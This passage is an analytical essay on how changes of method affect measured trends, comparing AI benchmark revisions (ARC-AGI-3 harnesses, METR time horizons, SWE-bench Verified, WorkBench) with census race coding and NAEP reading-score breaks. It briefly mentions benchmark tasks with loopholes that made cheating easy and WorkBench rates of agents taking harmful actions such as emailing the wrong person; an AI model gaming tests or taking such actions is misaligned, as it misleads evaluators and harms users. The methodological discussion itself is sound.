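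ARC Prize says one harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the other measures how well a model performs with the memory features its developer built for it. The division is sensible, but readers need to know which harness produced a score. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". The table on ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in the same column without labeling the harness, so anyone who plots that column will draw one line through scores from different harnesses.

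### METR's old and new harnesses

A change of harness doesn't always have a large effect. When METR revised its time horizons in January 2026, it moved from Vivaria, a system it had built itself, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. It ran five models on the old tasks in both:

| Time horizon in minutes | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet** | 56 | 59 |
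| **o3** | 94 | 78 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 122 | 164 |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 289 | 270 |

Three horizons fell and two rose, all within wide margins of error. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria when METR compared their results task by task, perhaps because Vivaria's prompts suited them slightly better. The difference has a modest effect on the trend. Opus 4.5's horizon was 31 times GPT-4o's in Vivaria (about 5 doublings) and 45 times in Inspect (about 5.5). On METR's new task set, each of the three models it ran in both systems had nearly the same horizon in both. METR concludes that the new harness explains only a small share of the change in its estimates.

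The contrast between this bridge study and ARC-AGI-3 suggests that what matters is whether one harness withholds something the model depends on.

### When a better prompt reveals ability and when it supplies help

If a prompt raises a score, the model may have had the ability all along, or the prompt may have done part of the work. GPT-5.6 Sol's results on the public ARC-AGI-3 games include examples of both:

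| Setup | Score |
|---|---|
| **Standard harness** | 13.3% |
| **Own reasoning kept, old material summarised** | 38.3% |
| **Schema, a harness with a built-in strategy** | 95.4% |

The rise from 13.3% to 38.3% reflects ability Sol already had, because the harness gave it only its own earlier thoughts, and a person playing the game would remember theirs.

The step to 95.4% is different because people devised the strategy Sol used. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe it in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema makes a model write each game's rules as a computer program, test the program against what happens, and use it to plan moves. Schema also reran any game that scored below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, which a player who doesn't know the score couldn't do. Sol still had to discover the rules of every game, so the 95.4%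 shows what it can do when told how to approach the task, but it isn't evidence that Sol would have found the method itself.

Asking a model to reason step by step falls between these cases. It is advice, but it contains nothing about the problem itself and works for many kinds of tasks. Worked examples are harder to classify because they can show a model the expected format or teach it the method.

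Choosing the best wording for each problem separately also helps the model, though less obviously, because only someone with the answer key can tell which wording worked. Thakur and colleagues describe a right answer after rewording as a hidden capability. But on a test with four options per question, a model that guessed at random would be right at least once in 21 tries on 99.8% of questions. Their best-case scores of 90 to 97% on such a test are therefore very weak evidence of what the models know.

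How much help a model should get from the prompt and surrounding software depends on what the score is for. A company that will use a model inside a carefully built harness should test it in that harness. Anyone worried about what a skilled user could make the model do should also test it with a carefully built harness. To show that models themselves have improved, testers need to give them the same help at both dates.

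A later model can do alone what an earlier model needed its harness's help to do. In ARC Prize's tests, GPT-6 Astra wrote the games' mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand. When it could run code, it also built simulations and search programs for individual games, which is close to the strategy that Schema's designers had to build in for Sol.

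## AI trends when the tasks or the formula change

Changing the tasks alters what a score measures, but researchers can still run old models on the new tasks and compare the results. METR did this for its January 2026 revision. It started with 170 tasks, removed 15, revised 53, left 102 unchanged and added 73, for a total of 228. Most of the removed and revised tasks had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or loopholes that made cheating easy. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

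### Old and new time horizons

METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, and some had been too far behind the best models of their day to affect the trend. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed a substantially different harness. The table shows half of the re-estimated models, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Time horizon in minutes | Old tasks | New tasks | Change |
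|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4, March 2023** | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| **GPT-4, November 2023** | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet** | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| **o3** | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| **Claude Opus 4** | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
| **GPT-5** | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

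Only the November version of GPT-4 ended up outside its old interval, and only slightly. METR attributes the changes mainly to the tasks and to chance, since it found little difference between the two harnesses. The harness can't have caused the fall for the March version of GPT-4, because METR ran that version on the new tasks in the old harness before the model was withdrawn.

These uneven changes make the trend steeper. OpenAI released GPT-5 877 days after the March version of GPT-4. On the old tasks, GPT-5's horizon was about 26 times as long as GPT-4's, which is 4.7 doublings, or one every 187 days. On the new tasks, it was about 61 times as long, which is 5.9 doublings, or one every 148 days.

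METR fits its trend to many models instead of two, and gets these doubling times:

| Period | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **Since 2019** | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| **Since 2023** | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| **Since 2024** | 109 days | 89 days |

METR describes progress since 2023 as 20% more rapid under the new method, which is roughly how much shorter the doubling time is. The number of doublings per year is about 26% higher, at 2.8 instead of 2.2, so the horizon grows almost sevenfold in a year instead of between four- and fivefold.

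The new estimate of 131 days lies inside the old interval, but the difference may still reflect more than chance. METR points out that the intervals describe how much the estimate would vary with an entirely new set of tasks. About two thirds of the new set comes from the old one, so chance should have moved the estimate less than the intervals suggest.

The trend since 2019 stayed the same partly because METR didn't rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and used their old estimates in both trends. GPT-4 also falls near the middle of the longer period, where a lower value changes the slope less than it worsens the fit of a straight line. METR notes that the fit is now slightly worse. The unchanged 196 days is therefore weak evidence that the new tasks would have left the long-run trend unchanged.

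METR thinks the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones because it had no strict rule for choosing tasks. It considers the new set better and accepts a small change in what the horizon measures. The revision made the acceleration after 2023 look larger but did not create it, since growth speeds up on both sets of tasks.

### Removing faulty tasks from SWE-bench

METR removed and added tasks at the same time, which makes it hard to tell how much the faulty ones had mattered. SWE-bench, a programming benchmark from 2023, allows a more direct comparison. Each task gives a model a real bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and the project's code from before the bug was fixed. The model writes a fix without seeing the tests used to grade it. To pass, the fix must solve the problem without breaking anything that already worked.

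Some of the tests in SWE-bench rejected correct fixes, and some bug reports were too vague to show what the tests required. In 2024, experienced software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks for OpenAI, with three engineers on each. OpenAI kept 500 and released them as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o had scored 16% on the original benchmark with the best open-source harness of the time. OpenAI reported that it scored 33.2% on the 500 tasks.

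A reader who plotted those two scores by date would think GPT-4o's ability had doubled. If GPT-4o's 16% also holds for the 1,699 tasks that the engineers reviewed, it solved about 9% of the discarded ones, so the filtering did not remove only impossible tasks. OpenAI found that scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so an easier mix can't explain the whole gain. OpenAI and the benchmark's creators also introduced a new harness for running the tests, which may account for a little of the gain.

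SWE-bench Verified became the standard measure of AI programming ability, and its remaining faults mattered more as scores rose. In the six months before February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI then audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each task. At least 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82, had flawed tests or descriptions. They make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, well above the 5 to 10% that Epoch AI had estimated earlier.

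If no model could pass a flawed task, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best models were already close to that. A model might still pass such a task by guessing what the test checks for, or by having seen the original fix during training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the benchmark "increasingly contaminated" because of this exposure during training, and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, also switched its public dashboard to Pro. According to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, Pro's public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages, while Verified uses only Python.

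Switching from Verified to Pro changes both the scores and how fast they appear to rise. GPT-5 scored 74.9% on Verified in August 2025 and 23.3% on Pro a month later. OpenAI reports that the best Pro score then rose to 80.3% in eight months. For much of that period, progress on Verified looked almost flat. The models were improving quickly, but Verified had few solvable tasks left that they hadn't already solved. OpenAI has since begun to examine Pro for faults as well.

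Changing the tasks can change the measured growth rate even when researchers convert scores to time horizons. In METR's original paper on the method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found a doubling time of about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified and 143 days on METR's own tasks. They suspect that the difference comes from the human times. The times for Verified are estimates for an engineer who already knows the code, while METR times contractors who don't. On some of METR's own programming work, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If the Verified estimates are especially low for easy tasks, they shorten the horizons of weak models most, which makes later growth look faster.

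### The formula behind the time horizon

To turn passes and failures into a time horizon, METR assumes that a model's chance of success falls with task length along a particular curve:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction t / h is 1 and p is 50% for any value of β. If a model has a horizon of two hours and β is 1, its predicted chance of success is 80% on a 30-minute task and 20% on an eight-hour task.

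For each model, METR's program searches for the values of h and β that best match the results. Until 3 March 2026, it also subtracted a penalty that grew with β, which made the fitted curves slightly too flat. METR found that this flattening affected strong and weak models in opposite ways.

Suppose, for example, that a strong model passes 80% of two-hour tasks, and that most of the available tasks are shorter than its horizon. Its curve reaches 50% at eight hours if β is 1 and at 11.3 hours if β is 0.8. Suppose also that a weak model passes 20% of two-minute tasks. Its curve reaches 50% at 30 seconds if β is 1 and at 21 seconds if β is 0.8. The lower β flattens the curve, which lengthens the strong model's horizon and shortens the weak one's, so the error exaggerated growth.

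The correction, which cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, did not settle which curve to use, and METR tried several reasonable alternatives. Most gave recent models shorter horizons, by up to 35%. Claude Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest horizon, was the most sensitive:

| Method | Time horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| **Corrected formula** | 12 hours |
| **All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passed** | 9 hours |
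| **Same β for every model** | about 8.3 hours |
| **Allowance for errors in the human times** | 7.6 hours |
| **Only tasks that METR has kept private** | 7.2 hours |
| **Private tasks and allowance for errors** | 5.3 hours |

The 9-hour figure is odd because counting tasks Opus 4.6 failed as successes shortens its horizon. The formula predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, but models occasionally fail them. To fit these few failures, the program flattens the curve, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. Without the failures, the curve falls more steeply and the 50% point moves back to shorter tasks.

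METR doesn't regard the shorter estimates as necessary corrections. The private-task figure is lower mainly because Opus 4.6 did very well on a few public machine-learning tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. The allowance for errors in the human times is very uncertain. Using the same β for every model has more support, since it best predicted results on tasks METR had left out of the fit.

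All these figures fall within the uncertainty that METR had already reported. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because Opus 4.6, like GPT-5.6 Sol later, could do most of METR's tasks, none of which took people more than 30 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally, but wrote in March that the forecast already felt much too conservative.

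### Levels and growth rates

Kwa and colleagues trusted the growth rate more than any single horizon, because an error that affects all models equally doesn't change the growth rate. For example, if METR chooses tasks that are easy for their length, all models get longer horizons.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from November 2026, supports this for errors in the human times. The reanalysis allowed for tasks that METR had timed on only a few people, or on which nobody had succeeded. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide horizons by 2.3, and counting failed human attempts would lengthen them by 28 to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

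METR's own change of tasks moved the doubling time since 2023 by 21%, more than twice as much. ErnestScribbler also describes a possible bias that can't be tested with the published data. If METR gave harder tasks to better programmers, their times would understate the difficulty of those tasks for an ordinary professional. The effect would grow with task length, so correcting it would change the slope.

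A doubling may also represent different amounts of progress at different points on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 models to estimate how difficult each of METR's 228 tasks is for AI. Difficulty rises fairly steadily with human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

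Both versions of GPT-4 fall in or near this flat stretch. When difficulty hardly changes with length, a slight shift in a model's success rate can change its horizon a lot. The 57% fall in the November version's horizon may therefore reflect only a small change in its success rate. Nguyen and Fithian question whether each doubling means the same gain in ability, though they do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They recommend publishing the horizons alongside charts of how difficulty varies with task length.

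METR changed its tasks again in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update by Kinniment and colleagues adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Progress remained exponential on some tasks that a program can check. Models did less well on tasks where success is a matter of judgement, such as designing a new AI test or scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, though they rated the newest models' attempts "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A trend that combines the two kinds of task would depend on the proportion of each.

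### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

A formula can also make steady improvement look like a sudden leap. Suppose a task has ten steps that must all be right, and a model has the same chance of getting each step right regardless of the others. Its chance of completing the task is the per-step accuracy raised to the tenth power. Per-step accuracy of 80% gives an 11% chance of success, 90% gives 35%, and 95% gives 60%.

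In the next table, each new model makes half as many errors per step as the one before:

| Per-step accuracy | Average steps right out of 10 | All ten right | Number of steps with a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.60** | 6.0 | 0.6% | 1.4 |
| **0.80** | 8.0 | 11% | 3.1 |
| **0.90** | 9.0 | 35% | 6.6 |
| **0.95** | 9.5 | 60% | 13.5 |
| **0.975** | 9.75 | 78% | 27.4 |

All three measures describe the same five models correctly, but they show different trends. Progress seems to slow down when it is counted in steps. The count of whole tasks shows the models going from almost complete failure to frequent success within three generations. The last column works like a time horizon measured in steps, and it roughly doubles from one model to the next.

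Researchers argued over this in 2023. Wei, Tay and colleagues had collected dozens of examples of emergent abilities in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On one set of arithmetic problems, for instance, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and the score rose sharply at 13 billion parameters.

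Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the metric. They tested GPT-3 models on arithmetic and gave partial credit based on how many edits it would take to correct the model's answer, and the jump became a smooth rise. When they used more problems, they also found that the smaller models did better than chance even when only fully correct answers counted. The shorter test had too few problems to distinguish a very low score from zero.

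They also examined BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities there appeared under two metrics. One gives credit only if the answer matches the key exactly, and the other only if the model rates the correct option as the most likely. They also produced similar jumps in image-processing models by choosing an all-or-nothing metric.

Wei and colleagues had already noted that exact matching could hide gradual progress, but they thought this explanation was incomplete because some jumps occurred on tasks where the model only had to choose a category. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023), Jason Wei added that exact matching is often what people care about. Someone who needs the product of two numbers has little use for an answer with most of the digits right. The two sides are compatible on this point, since a smooth metric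 can help predict when a model will become useful enough to pass an exact-match test.

Later evidence suggests the metric does not explain every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models of several sizes and tracked their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. On some tests of knowledge and mathematics, the models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain level, and then began to improve. The same threshold appeared under metrics that give partial credit.

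Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) that a model taking a multiple-choice test can steadily assign more probability to the correct answer without its score rising steadily, because the score also depends on how much probability it assigns to each wrong option. A forecaster would therefore have to predict the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the correct one.

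The ten-step calculation is a simplification, because steps are not always independent. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites experiments in which earlier mistakes made later ones more likely for models that did not reason before answering. When Qwen3 reasoned first, it stayed fairly accurate even at the hundredth turn. Models can also recover from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues examined failed runs and found that GPT-4 had kept repeating an unsuccessful action in 12 of 31, compared with 2 of 32 for the later model o1.

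*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes that an AI agent has about the same chance of failing in each minute of human work in a task. If so, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's data allow a rough test of this prediction, and Kwa and colleagues found that the fraction was only a quarter to a sixth. Success therefore falls more gradually with length than a constant failure rate predicts, probably in part because tasks of the same length differ so much in difficulty.

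## How to separate a change of method from a real change

Splitting a reported change into its two parts takes the number missing from the two-by-two table. Researchers have four ways to find it, or at least to find out whether the method mattered:

| Test | What researchers do | What they assume | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bridge study** | measure the same subjects by both methods | the subjects do not change in between | Hugging Face rescoring its models with Math-Verify |
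| **Unchanged series** | keep one series on the old method | the old method keeps its meaning and would pick up a real change | the CPS, which kept its race questions |
| **Conversion** | apply the old rule to the new data | the new data contain what the old rule needs | Ventura and Flores recoding Hispanics in the ACS |
| **Subgroup pattern** | look for a change that only the method would produce | no real change would look the same | White people of South African ancestry becoming "Black and White" |

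A bridge study is the most direct test because it produces the missing number. People who have just filled in one form may answer the next one differently, so statisticians often split a sample at random and use a different method for each half. The halves differ a little by chance, so the sample has to be large.

Designers can't replace such a trial with their own judgement. A federal working group recommended adding "Note, you may report more than one group" to the instructions for the new combined question on race and ethnicity. According to the Office of Management and Budget's *Revisions to OMB's Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2024), later testing found that considerably fewer people chose more than one group when the form included that note, and the office left it out.

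A series whose method stayed the same measures the real change. Subtracting that change from the change in the series with the new method gives the estimated method effect. If the series with the new method rises by 8 points and the other rises by 1, the estimated method effect is 7 points. This estimate is reliable only if the series with the unchanged method can record the real change. The CPS, for example, could not have recorded a move towards a racially Latino identity.

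Conversion requires no new measurements. But the new data may lack the information needed to apply the old rule, which is why Ventura and Flores had to use ancestry instead.

A subgroup pattern can be strong evidence that the method had an effect without showing how large the effect was. The South African case is clear, but it involves too few people to show much about the national total. The growth among people over 65 involves far more people but is less conclusive.

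The four tests can fail for different reasons, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than any single result. For the multiracial count, an unchanged series, a conversion and several subgroup patterns all support the same conclusion, but the evidence does not include a bridge study.

### The WorkBench scores in full

When Styles and Miller re-ran GPT-4 on both versions of WorkBench, they carried out a small bridge study. It divides the 54.7-point rise in the best published score into three steps:

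| Step | Scores | Points | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4 as published in 2024 → GPT-4 re-run on the old version** | 43% → 49% | 6 | unexplained |
| **GPT-4 on the old version → GPT-4 on the corrected version** | 49% → 57% | 8 | the benchmark |
| **GPT-4 → Claude Fable 5, both on the corrected version** | 57% → 97.7% | 40.7 | the model |

The last step makes up about three quarters of the rise.

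The new harness is the most likely reason for the first 6 points, since one of GPT-4's two largest sources of error in 2024 was failing to follow the old harness's format. But Styles and Miller do not state which harness or which version of GPT-4 they used for the two re-runs. Chance alone probably can't account for the difference, because two runs would typically differ by less than 3 points even if each of the 690 tasks were a coin toss.

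Some of the next 8 points, which Styles and Miller describe as the benchmark becoming fairer, may come from better instructions and tools, which would make the gain partly a harness effect. Eight points are about 55 tasks, and Styles and Miller changed the wording or the answer key on 56. For those changes alone to explain the gain, GPT-4 would have had to fail nearly all of those tasks before and pass nearly all of them afterwards, which is unlikely for a model that passes about half of all tasks. Their wider count of 90 to 95 tasks includes other fixes that let a correct attempt pass. They also rewrote the tool descriptions to list the values each command accepts, and raised the limit on one search tool from 5 results to 200.

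The real change, measured on the corrected version, is 40.7 points. Styles and Miller do not report a score for Fable 5 on the old version, but the number of affected tasks gives a rough range, and most of the rise remains at either end of it. If Fable 5 had failed all 95 affected tasks, it would have scored about 84%, or 35 points more than GPT-4's 49%. If the faults had not lowered its score, the difference would be 49 points.

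The more serious doubt is whether Fable 5 had memorised some of the answers. Styles and Miller kept no tasks private and cannot cleanly separate ability from memory, so they advise treating the improvement in results over time as an upper bound on real progress. Re-running GPT-4 on the same tasks does not resolve this doubt, because only Fable 5 could have trained on them.

Other models' scores give some reassurance that memorised answers don't explain all of the improvement. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, the same month as the original WorkBench paper, scored 69% on the corrected version, 12 points more than GPT-4. Memorisation can hardly explain that gain. GPT-5.1 came out much later, and its training data could easily have included the tasks, yet it scored only 60%. Exposure evidently doesn't guarantee a high score, although it could still have raised the scores of the best models. Testing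 models on new, unpublished tasks would settle the matter, and Styles and Miller recommend writing some.

The same series break affects Styles and Miller's figures on harmful actions. GPT-4 took a harmful action, such as emailing the wrong person, on 26% of tasks in 2024, compared with 1.9% for Fable 5. The 26% comes from the old harness and the uncorrected tasks, and they give no new figure for GPT-4. The closest substitute is GPT-4 Turbo, which took harmful actions on 22.3% of tasks in the 2026 runs, so nearly all of the improvement seems to be real.

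### The reading scores that fell too fast

The best-known bridge study of this kind began with an embarrassing result from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests a national sample of American students aged 9, 13 and 17. The 1986 reading scores of 9- and 17-year-olds were far below those of 1984.

Archie Lapointe, NAEP's executive director, did not believe the drop in reading scores. He thought everyone would have noticed a decline that large, Rothman reported in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (1988). The 13-year-olds' reading scores looked normal, as did scores in other subjects, and neither test publishers nor state officials had seen similar drops on their own reading tests. NAEP postponed its report on reading trends while it looked for an explanation. One possibility its staff considered was that students had taken the test on the day the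 space shuttle Challenger exploded.

Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control, which left the many small changes in how NAEP had run the test. They concluded that nobody could estimate the effect of those changes from the existing data, which is the same problem as the empty cell in the two-by-two table.

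A panel appointed by the Education Department also blamed changes in the test. According to Rothman's *NAEP’s ‘Anomaly’ Blamed on Changes In Test’s Design* (1988), the panel noted that in 1986 students had taken the test 22 days earlier in the year and had to answer more questions about their background. The gap between strong and weak readers had also widened, and the panel suspected that the changes had hurt weak readers most. It also thought the 1984 scores might have been unusually high, because stricter graduation rules may have pushed some weak students out of school.

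One panel member, Jeanne Chall, who directed Harvard's reading laboratory, disagreed. She argued that the fall was real and that schools had caused it, partly by teaching less phonics, the method of sounding out words from their letters. Edward Haertel of Stanford, who chaired the panel, replied that curricula do not change that fast. One could likewise reply that identities do not change fast enough to explain the jump in the ACS between 2019 and 2020.

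To settle the question, NAEP gave both the 1984 and the 1986 versions of the test to students in 1988. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) published the analysis as *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*. Rothman's summary, *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (1990), reported that average reading ability declined slightly between 1984 and 1986 at all three ages and returned to its 1984 level by 1988. The large falls in the 1986 results probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context.

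So the large apparent decline included a small real one. The real decline gives little support to Chall's explanation, since a shift in teaching methods would be unlikely to reverse within two years. The method effect also seems to have differed by age. The 13-year-olds had appeared to improve slightly in 1986, but the bridge study found a slight decline for them too.

Part of the drop remained unexplained. The 1990 analysis described its results as "not fully understood", and NAEP again left the 1986 scores out of its trend report. Zwick (1992), in *Statistical and Psychometric Issues in the Measurement of Educational Achievement Trends*, attributes the drop only "in part" to the changed order and context of the questions. A bridge study can measure the combined effect of several changes without showing which of them caused it.

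Beaton, Zwick and their four colleagues ended with advice that people who work on tests still quote: "When measuring change, do not change the measure." They also recommended that NAEP use a new question for long-term trends only after it had appeared in two consecutive tests.

NAEP had kept many of its questions, but scores changed because those questions appeared in a different context. A company that keeps a benchmark's tasks but changes the prompt or the harness could see scores change for a similar reason. NAEP's staff looked for a method effect because the result was unbelievable, not because they had changed the test. If the same changes had caused a believable fall, they might well have published it as a real one.

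The multiracial count was easier to believe. Starr and Pao write that neither social scientists nor journalists examined it seriously when it came out, although some researchers asked the Census Bureau for a rerun that year.

### Keeping an old test alive

The advice not to change the measure is hard to follow for a test that is supposed to reflect what schools teach. NAEP dealt with this from the mid-1980s by running two tests. The main one follows the curriculum, while a smaller one, the long-term trend assessment, keeps the old questions and procedures. Kolen explains in *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* that the smaller test used the same booklets each time.

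The same question can measure something different when it is reused. Kolen repeats an example from Zwick about a science question on acid rain, which NAEP used four times between 1978 and 1988. The question became easier, presumably because acid rain was in the news and not because students had learned more science. WorkBench's public tasks may have become easier for newer models in a similar way.

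Continuing to give an old test also costs money. By December 2016, officials had postponed that year's long-term trend assessment to 2020 and then to 2024, mainly for budget reasons, as Haertel notes in *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments* (2016). Where this assessment overlaps with the main NAEP test, their trend lines differ slightly, so the two give different estimates of how much reading has improved.

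In 2004 NAEP had to modernise the long-term test, and this time it planned the bridge study in advance. *Comparison of Bridge and Modified Assessments* describes how NAEP randomly assigned students to the old or new version. About 14,000 took the old reading test and 24,000 took the new one. The new version dropped outdated passages and moved the background questions to the end. It also included extra help, called accommodations, for students with disabilities and those still learning English, so more of them could take part.

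On NAEP's reading test, 9-year-olds averaged 219 on the old version and 216 on the new one. The 3-point gap mainly reflects the inclusion of students who received accommodations, not harder questions. NAEP first left those students out and set the two averages equal, which removed any difference in difficulty between the versions, and then put them back in.

Setting the averages equal corrects for a method effect that is the same for every group. To check whether the effect varied between groups, NAEP compared each group's scores on the old and new versions, dividing students by sex, ethnic group, region and type of school. The only differences were that 9-year-old boys scored 4 points lower on the new version in both reading and mathematics, and 17-year-olds in rural schools scored 4 points lower in mathematics. With so many comparisons, a few differences of this size could arise by chance.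 NAEP judged that the trend could continue on the new test.

### What stands in the way of a bridge study in AI

In principle, AI researchers can compare two versions of a test much more easily than NAEP can. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training, which do not change in storage. Researchers can therefore give the same model both versions, even years later, without the first affecting its answers to the second.

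No such stored copy exists of the people who answered the 2010 census. The bureau could send some of them the 2020 form today, but they are now more than 15 years older, and some may see themselves differently. It can no longer learn how they would have answered that form in 2010. It can still learn how people today would answer the 2010 form, by giving that form to a random half of a new sample and the 2020 form to the other half. The bureau has run larger experiments, including a 2015 test of question designs that covered 1.2 million homes and re-interviewed about 75,000 respondents to learn how they preferred to identify.

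The advantage for AI lasts only as long as someone can run the old model. When a company withdraws a model that only it can run, researchers can no longer retest it, just as they can't go back and give the 2010 census respondents a different form. METR could not re-estimate some of its time horizons for this reason. Models with downloadable weights avoid the problem. For the others, researchers need to run the old models on a new test as soon as it exists, or at least save their answers. Saved answers can be scored again with a new grader, as in Hugging Face's case, but a new prompt or new tasks require running the model again.

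Some old models, such as GPT-2 in METR's revision, are available but can't use the new harness. Others gain nothing from some of its features. For example, a harness that preserves a model's private reasoning doesn't help a model that produces none. If a model can't use the harness, researchers can give it a score of zero, which treats its failure to use the software as a lack of ability, or build it a separate harness, which brings back the difference in method they wanted to remove. The zero may be fair for a company choosing software today, but it exaggerates the rise in ability over time.

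New models cause trouble at the other end of the scale because they outgrow old tests. Take two invented tests, an easy old one and a hard new one:

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model** | 40% | 1% |
| **Middle model** | 85% | 20% |
| **New model** | 99% | 60% |

The table is of limited use even with every cell filled. On the old test, the new model leads the middle one by 14 points, but the largest possible lead was 15. On the new test, the old model scores so close to zero that a much worse model would score about the same. Only the middle model gets an informative score on both tests, so any link between the tests depends on it. With several such models, researchers can estimate how scores on one test correspond to scores on the other, if the correspondence is about the same for all kinds of models. Researchers have reason to check this, because a new grader raised the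 Qwen and DeepSeek models' scores by very different amounts.

WorkBench is close to this point. Fable 5 fails only about 16 of the 690 tasks, so the next model can improve on it by 2.3 points at most. Anyone connecting WorkBench to a harder successor should run mid-range models, such as GPT-4o, on both benchmarks while those models are still available.

### What publishers release

Outsiders' ability to run these tests depends largely on what the publisher releases. Raw answers are the most useful, because anyone can apply any coding rule to them. Results for each task, which METR publishes, let other researchers try a different formula but not a different grader. Two overlapping series, like NAEP's in 2004 or METR's old and new time horizons, show the effect of the method change for the subjects they cover. Styles and Miller released the corrected tasks and the harness, so others can add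 models to the comparison.

The Census Bureau released only the table matching its old codes to its new ones. Such a table might show that "Argentinean" is coded as Some Other Race, but the size of the method effect depends on how many people ticked only White and then wrote "Argentinean".

Privacy is a good reason not to publish what individual households wrote, but it does not prevent the Census Bureau from publishing national totals, such as the number of people who ticked one box and were counted as two races. AI developers do not face this privacy problem with test answers.

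Federal guidance already asks for something like this. The working group on race and ethnicity standards, as Starr and Pao quote it, held that when agencies adopt any revision of the categories, it should come with a "crosswalk", a table or procedure for translating between the old categories and the new ones. The crosswalk's stated purpose is to let researchers adjust historical series and make comparisons.

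The bureau's table does not serve the stated purpose, because researchers cannot adjust a series without knowing how many people moved from one category to another. The bureau can still argue that it complied, and even that the principle did not apply, since the race categories were the same in 2020 as in 2010 and only the form and coding had changed.

The government has gone further for the 2024 standards. Members of the public asked for tools to connect the old data with the new, and the working group has produced a basic program that does this. The Office of Management and Budget does not require agencies to use it, and expects better methods once they have collected more data under the new standards. Survey reports must describe any coding procedures and any method used to fill in missing answers. *Understanding the New OMB Race and Ethnicity Standards* (2025), a guide from the American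 Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), suggests ways for researchers outside government to weight and bridge the data.

Researchers will probably need ways to separate changes of method from real changes for years. Under the timetable in the Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026), agencies have until March 2029 to comply and can switch at different times, so each federal series could have its break in a different year. This makes the series harder to combine, but until the last agency switches, researchers can compare series that have switched with those that still use the old categories.

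## Self-report as the standard for the census, and what stands in its place for AI

A bridge study shows how much a new method changed a figure, but not which method was more accurate. That depends on what the figure is supposed to measure. The Census Bureau intends its race question to record how people identify, so their own answers have special authority. A model's statements about itself don't have that authority for AI benchmarks, because benchmarks are supposed to measure what the model can do.

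### The argument against the recoding

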